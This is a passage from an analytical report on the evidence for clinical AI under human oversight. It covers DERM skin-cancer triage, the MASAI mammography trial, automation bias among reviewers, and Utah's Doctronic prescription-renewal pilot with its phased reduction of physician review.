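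A cancer registry is better because it records diagnoses wherever they are made. A hospital could send it a list of discharged patients and ask which had skin cancer a year or two later. NICE names England's national registry as a possible source of data but doesn't require anyone to use it. The registry would probably work best for melanoma. The British Association of Dermatologists notes that official statistics leave out other skin cancers because they are so common. The association is working with the registration service to improve the data.

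### Why a high negative predictive value is easy to reach

A test's negative predictive value is the share of people it clears who don't have cancer. Only 6% of urgent referrals are cancer, so even a useless test scores 94%. Supporters of DERM often cite this measure. One respondent to NICE's consultation called a figure of 99.85% "truly astonishing", and NHS England also wanted the committee to consider the measure. The table applies four rules to 10,000 urgent referrals, of which 600 are cancer.

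| Rule | Cancers missed | People discharged | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge everyone | 600 | 10,000 | 94.0% |
| Toss a coin | 300 | 5,000 | 94.0% |
| Test with 80% sensitivity, 73% specificity | 120 | 6,982 | 98.3% |
| Test with 95% sensitivity, 73% specificity | 30 | 6,892 | 99.6% |

The third test misses one cancer in five, which no dermatologist would accept, yet its negative predictive value (the share of people it discharges who are free of cancer) is more than 98%. The last test misses a quarter as many cancers, but its negative predictive value is only 1.3 percentage points higher. This value is even higher for a single type of cancer, because each type is rarer than all types combined.

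A discharged patient wants to know this number because it describes her chance of being safe, but a hospital deciding whether to trust the system should look first at how many cancers it misses.

### Results since the decision

*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, gives the newest figures from the NHS. They cover patients seen in 31 NHS services between December 2023 and November 2025. DERM assessed 116,419 lesions, of which 90,236 (77.5%) had a known outcome. Sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1% across the types of cancer and pre-cancer.

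DERM's negative predictive value was 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. About 10.7% of the lesions with a known outcome were cancers and 2.1% were melanomas, so discharging every patient would have given values of 89.3% and 97.9%. DERM did well by this comparison, since a lesion it called benign was about one-twentieth as likely to be cancer as the average lesion in the data.

A dermatologist gave every lesion in the study a second read to avoid verification bias, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When nobody took a biopsy, McLauchlan and colleagues accepted the dermatologist's opinion that a lesion was benign. A cancer that both DERM and the dermatologist judged benign would therefore count as a correct discharge. Some of the 26,183 lesions without a known outcome could also be missed cancers.

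The results for benign lesions also depend on which ones researchers count. DERM cleared 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy showed to be benign. Evidently, DERM also tends to flag the benign lesions that dermatologists find suspicious enough to biopsy.

An American study avoided most of the verification problem by recruiting only patients with a lesion already selected for biopsy. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports that DERM+, a version of the product, caught 93.7% of the melanomas, 100% of the squamous cell carcinomas and 99.2% of the basal cell carcinomas. Because a doctor had already found each of these lesions suspicious, the study can't show how often the system misses a melanoma that looks harmless.

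Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, the independent researchers who reviewed the evidence for NICE, published their full assessment, *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, in February 2026. They concluded that DERM could halve the number of patients referred to dermatologists while still finding 95% of skin cancers. They also judged the accuracy data too limited for a full economic assessment and thought the effect on patients and clinicians was still unclear.

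### What the second read caught

In the government's evaluation, second readers at four sites checked about 2,100 of DERM's discharges and overturned 754 of them (36%). Hospital dermatologists then looked at these patients and discharged 307 of them anyway. Seven of the 754 had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. Second readers therefore caught about one cancer for every 300 discharges they checked, and a hospital that drops the second read could miss these cancers.

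This makes the second read look expensive, as do NICE's figures. NICE cites an estimate that a professional's review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. A hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals would have about 7,500 suitable for DERM, including around 450 cancers. Without the second read, the hospital would miss about 14 more of these cancers. Skin Analytics estimates that removing the second read would save a hospital of this size about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000.

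Whether this is a good exchange depends on what the hospital does with the 900 appointments. The company and NHS England point out that at least a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are found in patients on the non-urgent waiting list. If one in every 65 freed appointments led to earlier diagnosis of an equally serious cancer, the gain would match the loss. That seems achievable, but nobody has shown that it happens. NICE's experts worried that many discharged patients would join the non-urgent queue because their skin condition still needed treatment, using up the time DERM had saved.

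Two hospital clinicians who use DERM gave NICE their own counts. At a hospital in East Anglia, DERM had missed four cancers in almost 9,000 cases, and staff had stopped doing second reads in September 2024. At another, it had missed six in more than 12,000, including two early invasive melanomas and one rare cancer. The second clinician also said they knew of 18 missed or delayed cancers on the hospital's other pathways in eight months. These counts have no common denominator, so they can't show that DERM is safer. A fair test has to compare DERM with the care patients actually get, because that care also misses cancers.

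### The Swedish mammography trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two readings.

In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk images the program also marked suspicious areas. No woman got an all-clear from the software alone, whereas autonomous DERM discharges patients without a doctor checking them.

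Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the trial's main result in *The Lancet* after following the women for two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
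| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers in it. But a screening programme can find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so the researchers chose interval cancers as the main outcome, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. Some of these cancers grew quickly after the mammogram, and others were already visible on it but radiologists missed them.

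Counting interval cancers largely solves the verification problem. Women with a clear mammogram don't have a biopsy, but a tumour that later causes symptoms will usually appear in their medical records. Both groups had the same follow-up, so any cancers it missed should be about equally common in each. The evidence on DERM includes neither a randomised comparison group nor a complete count of later cancers among the people it discharged.

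There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI if the confidence interval ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher, and the upper end of 1.18 is just within that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but it doesn't show that it was better, because the confidence interval includes 1.

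The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but it had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others might never have caused harm, and treating those women would be unnecessary. Later screening rounds could help distinguish the two.

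### What one trial leaves open

MASAI tested one program, with one make of mammography machine, in one part of Sweden. Most of the radiologists were fairly experienced. The researchers didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the program works equally well for women of different racial and ethnic groups.

The rule for choosing one reader or two may also not work elsewhere. Transpara's developers set its scale so that roughly a tenth of mammograms would fall into each score. With other machines or other women, the share that scores 10 could differ. If it doubled, radiologists would lose some of the saved time, and if it halved, more women with cancer might get only one reading. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model had the same difficulty choosing a threshold.

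In countries where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, such as the United States, there is no second reading to eliminate. The nearest equivalent would be to let software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist, which MASAI didn't test.

The trial took almost five years from its first patient to its main result, and developers update their software much faster. A hospital that buys the program today may therefore get a different version from the one tested. It has good reason to expect similar results, but to confirm them it would need to track interval cancers among its own patients.

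### Readers who follow wrong suggestions

Both systems keep a human reader for some cases, but that reader is a useful safeguard only if she can disagree with the software when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence points against it, can make that harder.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and put each one in a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

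| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, no patient's health depended on the answers, and a reader could miss the exact category and still make the right decision about further tests. But the drop is so large that some of it would probably still occur in a clinic.

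AI advice can also sway skin specialists. Tschandl and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2020 that good AI advice made clinicians more accurate at diagnosing skin lesions. When the researchers altered the advice to favour a wrong diagnosis, it misled clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

Following the machine matters because a second check is most useful when its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Suppose two readers each miss 20% of cancers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4% (20% of 20%). But if the second reader accepts the first reader's answer half the time without question, she misses 60% of the cancers the first reader missed (the 50% where she accepts the answer, plus 20% of the rest). Together they then miss 12% of all cancers, three times as many, although neither has become less skilled.

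DERM and dermatologists seem to miss some of the same cancers. If DERM alone misses 5% of cancers and a second read reduces this to 2%, the second reader catches only three in five of the cancers DERM misses, whereas dermatologists working from photographs caught 97% of all cancers in DERM-005. Automation bias could explain part of the gap, but more likely some cancers look harmless to everyone, especially when the dermatologist sees the same photograph as DERM. A reviewer who examined the patient in person might catch more.

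DERM's second readers seem to have trusted it too little rather than too much. They overturned more than a third of its discharges, and most of those patients turned out not to have cancer. Every overturned discharge takes up a dermatologist's time. The readers' caution may also fade, because someone who finds one cancer in every 300 cases has little reason to keep looking hard after hundreds of correct discharges in a row.

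For patients with darker skin, the reviewer's own accuracy is also a limit. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Groh and colleagues tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors on photographs of skin diseases. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. AI assistance made both groups more accurate overall but widened the gap between skin tones for the primary-care doctors. Most of the diseases were not cancers, so the exact figures don't apply to DERM, but the results are a reason to have a dermatologist rather than a generalist do the reviews that NICE asks for.

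NICE suggests that Skin Analytics could watch for automation bias by tracking how often clinicians disagree with DERM over time. A falling rate could mean either that clinicians have stopped checking DERM's answers or that DERM is making fewer mistakes. A hospital could tell these apart by asking some dermatologists to judge a random sample of lesions without seeing DERM's answer. If they disagreed with DERM much more often than colleagues who had seen its answer, those colleagues would probably be deferring to it.

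## An AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

In Utah, patients with chronic conditions can renew a prescription through an AI system made by Doctronic, a New York company that also sells video visits with doctors. So far, a physician has checked every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Under the company's contract with the state, physicians will later check renewals only after they have gone to the pharmacy, and eventually will check only a sample. Because the contract sets out these steps for taking the human out of the decision, anyone can work out how much evidence each stage will produce.

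The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in its title, all the parties signed it in October 2025. For 12 months, the state's licensing division will take no action against Doctronic for letting an AI authorise renewals. Patients keep their right to sue if a renewal harms them.

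### What the AI may renew and when it must escalate

The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of 192 drugs. The list includes vitamins, allergy tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, heart drugs and blood thinners. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Patients can have only a limited number of renewals before they have to see a clinician.

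A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system matches the name and the drug, then looks up her latest prescriptions in Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. It asks why she takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy.

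The AI must pass the case to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, if pieces of information conflict, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. It must also escalate when a case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. These thresholds are automation thresholds, but the agreement doesn't give their values or explain how Doctronic chose them. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

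Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a comparison of its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Company scientists wrote the paper, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it had no independent review. The comparison also tested how well the AI handled new complaints, whereas a renewal requires checking whether something has changed that makes the drug unsafe, even if the patient feels well. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the newspaper that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

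### How physician review shrinks

| Phase | Patients | Decisions that physicians review | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | All | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | All | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Some press accounts of the first two phases differ from the signed agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The agreement sets a total of 250 patients for the whole system. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, reads it the same way. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*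 reported that the company would check 10% of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, physicians review every decision in that phase, and sampling starts only in phase three. The Office's director can amend these terms in writing.

The first point makes a large difference because the list has nine classes of drug. Reviewing 250 cases in each class would mean 2,250 reviews, while a total of 250 patients would average about 28 per class and 1.3 per drug. Only five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners or similar drugs that prevent clots, so if requests were spread evenly over the list, physicians would review requests from about seven patients on these drugs before phase one ended.

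The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but doesn't set the results required to move to the next phase. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce promised in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that phase two would start only after the system had shown "consistent safety". Officials will have to decide what counts as consistent safety when they see the results.

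### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a recent laboratory result. After a second physician reviewed those cases, at least one physician thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases.

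Only the disagreements went to a second reader, so this step could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first reader approved 91 and questioned 9, and the second reader approved 6 of the 9.

If the two physicians are equally strict, each should question about the same number of the other's approvals. The second physician approved 6 that the first had questioned, so if she had read all 100, she would probably also have questioned about 6 of the 91 that the first approved.

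| How to count agreement | Share of recommended renewals |
|---|---|
| At least one physician approves | 97% |
| The first physician approves | 91% |
| Both physicians approve (estimate) | 85% |

The same estimate supports the claim in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Under the estimate, the two readers would agree on 88 renewals in 100, the 85 that both approve and the 3 that both question. That is close to 91, and it would be unreasonable to expect a system to agree with physicians much more often than they agree with one another.

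Physicians thought that 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious. Based on these figures and the first readers' answers, physicians wanted more information in about 26 of every 100 requests. The AI escalated 19 of these, or about three-quarters, and recommended renewal for the other 6 or 7. That fraction is a more useful measure than the 97% figure. A system that approved every request would have agreed with the physicians 74% of the time, compared with 85% for this one.

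All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, which has an interest in a high agreement rate. They also judged each renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a symptom, the reviewer wouldn't know about it either, and both could make the same mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, may also have raised the agreement rate.

### Physician agreement and patient outcomes

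A physician's approval shows that a renewal looked reasonable at the time, but the renewal may still have caused harm. In a letter to Utah's medical board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone can't establish that the system is safe to use independently, and that evaluators should also check whether it misses clinically significant problems.

The evidence on harm is limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its pilot progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements it reported as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the Office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

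These reports depend on someone connecting an injury to a renewal. A patient who bleeds internally two months after renewing a blood thinner will go to a hospital, not to Doctronic. The agreement requires the company to report harm only when it "becomes aware" of it. The patient's own doctor may not know about the renewal, because Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Such gaps create verification bias, as happens when a skin-cancer service doesn't follow up the people it discharges. A better method would be to link the renewals to hospital and death records and compare these patients with similar ones who renewed through a doctor.

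Some dangerous cases may also look ordinary to the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined what information the system lacks when it has only Surescripts data and the patient's answers. A full medical record may contain recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a pregnancy. It may also show that a doctor has stopped a drug that the pharmacy data still lists as active.

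Suppose 1,000 patients give the same answers and have the same pharmacy records, but 10 of them have failing kidneys that make the drug unsafe. An AI that approves all 1,000 with 99% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and no confidence threshold can separate the 10 from the rest. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would miss them too. Only a blood test or the medical record would reveal the problem.

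The Office nevertheless decided not to require access to medical records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and that it record their reasons if they refuse. The Office pointed out that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary-care provider, and that pharmacists in most states can already give some emergency refills without seeing a full record. But it acknowledged that missing records matter most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

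The Office also argued that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. This argument is less convincing, because the memo names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also proposes laboratory checks for several other drugs that the AI may renew.

### How many clean cases it takes

Suppose that phase one ends without a single serious error. If each renewal has a probability $p$ of a serious error, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ cases is

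$$(1-p)^n$$

Statisticians usually take the highest plausible error rate to be the $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%. For large $n$, this $p$ is close to $3/n$, so they call the method the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
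| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A system that made a serious error in 1 of every 200 renewals would still have a 29% chance of getting through 250 cases without one. Even if both review phases found no serious errors, the true error rate could still be more than 2 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors, or about 4,700 with one.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. If the AI escalates 28% of requests, 250 patients with one request each produce only 180 recommended renewals, and the limit rises from 1.2% to about 1.7%. If reviewers recognise only half of the serious errors, the limit doubles again, to about 3.3%. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that many users come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Counting these extra renewals adds little evidence because renewals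 for the same patient share one medical history and so aren't independent.

The upper limit on the serious error rate is far higher for any one type of drug. Seven cases without a serious error among patients on blood thinners would be compatible with a rate of about 35%. Nobody thinks the true rate is close to that, but the reasons come from general medical knowledge, not from the pilot. If each class had received 250 reviews, as some accounts described, the limit would have been 1.2% for each.

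### What a monthly sample can find

In phase three, physicians will review 5–10% of renewals each month. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A random 10% sample contains 1,000 renewals, and the chance that none of them is harmful is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The state would therefore have a 37% chance of seeing an audit that found no harmful renewals when about ten patients had received one. The chance rises to 61% with a 5% sample, or with a 10% sample if the reviewer recognises only half of the harmful renewals she reads.

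When an audit finds a harmful renewal, about nine others are likely to be among the 9,000 that nobody read. The patient may also have taken the drug for weeks by then. Sampling can show that a system has become much worse, and over many months it can give a reasonable estimate of the error rate, but it can't protect individual patients as phase one does.

Doctronic could find more errors with the same number of reviews by checking more renewals of riskier drugs. For example, five of the ten harmful renewals might involve blood thinners, which account for 300 of the 10,000 renewals. If physicians read all 300 and a random 700 of the rest, they would see all five, whereas a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful renewal in total. The agreement calls its method "a structured sampling approach" but doesn't require extra reviews for riskier drugs.

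### Why the evidence expires

Three thousand clean cases would be evidence only about the patients, drugs and software involved, and all of these can change. The first patients chose to try a new online service, and the Office admits in its memo that it doesn't know how they differ from other patients. Later users may be older, have more illnesses or find it harder to describe their symptoms. If the service becomes popular with people who have no doctor, it will also have more patients whose blood tests are long out of date.

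Doctronic plans to add drugs if the pilot shows that the system is safe. Pavelle mentioned injectables and GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. A good record with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system can safely renew a drug with different side effects and different reasons to stop taking it.

The company may also change how readily the AI approves a renewal. Adam Oskowitz, its other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that it can "tune the system" to approve more medications, now that physicians have called some escalations overly cautious. Suppose tuning raises the share of requests that the AI approves from 72% to 80%. For every 100 requests, the AI then approves 8 that it used to escalate. If all 8 were overly cautious escalations, physicians will agree with about 92% of the AI's approvals. If the 8 are a random sample of escalated requests, physicians will have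 wanted to hold back more than two-thirds of them, and agreement will fall to about 85%.

The earlier results can't show which of these will happen, because the old version never approved those cases. The state seems to understand the risk. In its data sheet, which TechTarget quotes, the Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

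The agreement allows regular updates to the system's clinical guidelines and safety settings, but it doesn't require the reviews to start again after an update. An update in phase three could therefore reach every patient while physicians read only 5–10% of the renewals. A simple remedy would be to send each new drug, and each type of case that an update newly allows the AI to approve, back to phase one. Mello has warned of a similar problem she calls "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

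### The physicians' objections and the state's answer

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a physician has to check the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

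Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, said in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to judge whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's AI asks about side effects, so it may pick up the rash. It is less clear how well it judges whether the drug is the cause, and the published agreement rates don't separate such cases from simple ones.

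The state refused the next day. It said the pilot was operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the agreement if problems arose. It also invited the board to examine the data. This is a good answer about phase one, but most of the board's concerns are about what happens when physicians no longer approve each renewal in advance. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

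The criticism led to changes. In its May memo, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent clots, it wanted the AI to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting drugs and recent or planned procedures, and to escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. It also wanted a physician visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. The state's slides list one drug removed and clearer procedures for certain others. Clinical experts had reviewed the list before the launch and removed several risky drugs, but not flecainide.

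The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, but Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* quotes Mello as saying that courts haven't yet worked out who is liable.

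### Expected benefits and current status

The case for the pilot is that patients are harmed when they run out of medicine. The Office cites estimates that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100–300 billion. Doctronic argues in *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* that the fair comparison is with patients who can't get a timely renewal. Its service takes minutes, is available at any hour and cost $4 per renewal at launch.

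The comparison is the right one, but the 125,000 deaths include people who stop taking a drug because of its side effects, forget it or can't afford it. Pavelle himself attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including the cost. The pilot's benefit depends on how many of its users would otherwise have gone without their medicine. Suppose 10 in 10,000 renewals cause serious harm. If 500 of the 10,000 patients would otherwise have run out, and 2% of those 500 would have come to serious harm as a result, the service prevents as much harm as it causes. If only 100 would have run out, it causes five times as much as it prevents.

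Nobody has measured these numbers yet. After three months, the Office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as help in several languages, because it had scheduled most measurements for later phases. Mello argues in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the pilot deserves careful analysis rather than outright dismissal, since renewals add unpaid work for overloaded prescribers and many long-term prescriptions change little.

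Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The state had begun an independent review, which should show whether physicians who don't work for Doctronic reach the same conclusions. The company also plans to publish peer-reviewed studies. The agreement ends in late October 2026 unless the state extends it, which it can do once, for up to 12 months.

The wider programme is growing. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported on 9 October that Utah also has pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. Legion's AI renews some psychiatric drugs, and its staged review also begins with 250 requests. The state has asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. Each new system needs its own evidence, because a clean record for one company's AI is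 a poor guide to how another's will perform.

### What European law requires

Two provisions of European law would affect a similar service in the European Union, though they don't govern the Utah pilot. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. When such a decision uses health data, the only exceptions are the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, in either case with suitable safeguards. A company that relies on consent must let the patient contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Phase-one renewals would probably fall outside Article 22 if the physicians' review is genuine, but most phase-three renewals would probably fall within it.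 Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding a system's limits, staying alert to automation bias, overriding the system's output and stopping it. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Software that renews prescriptions would probably count as high-risk because it would be a medical device. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
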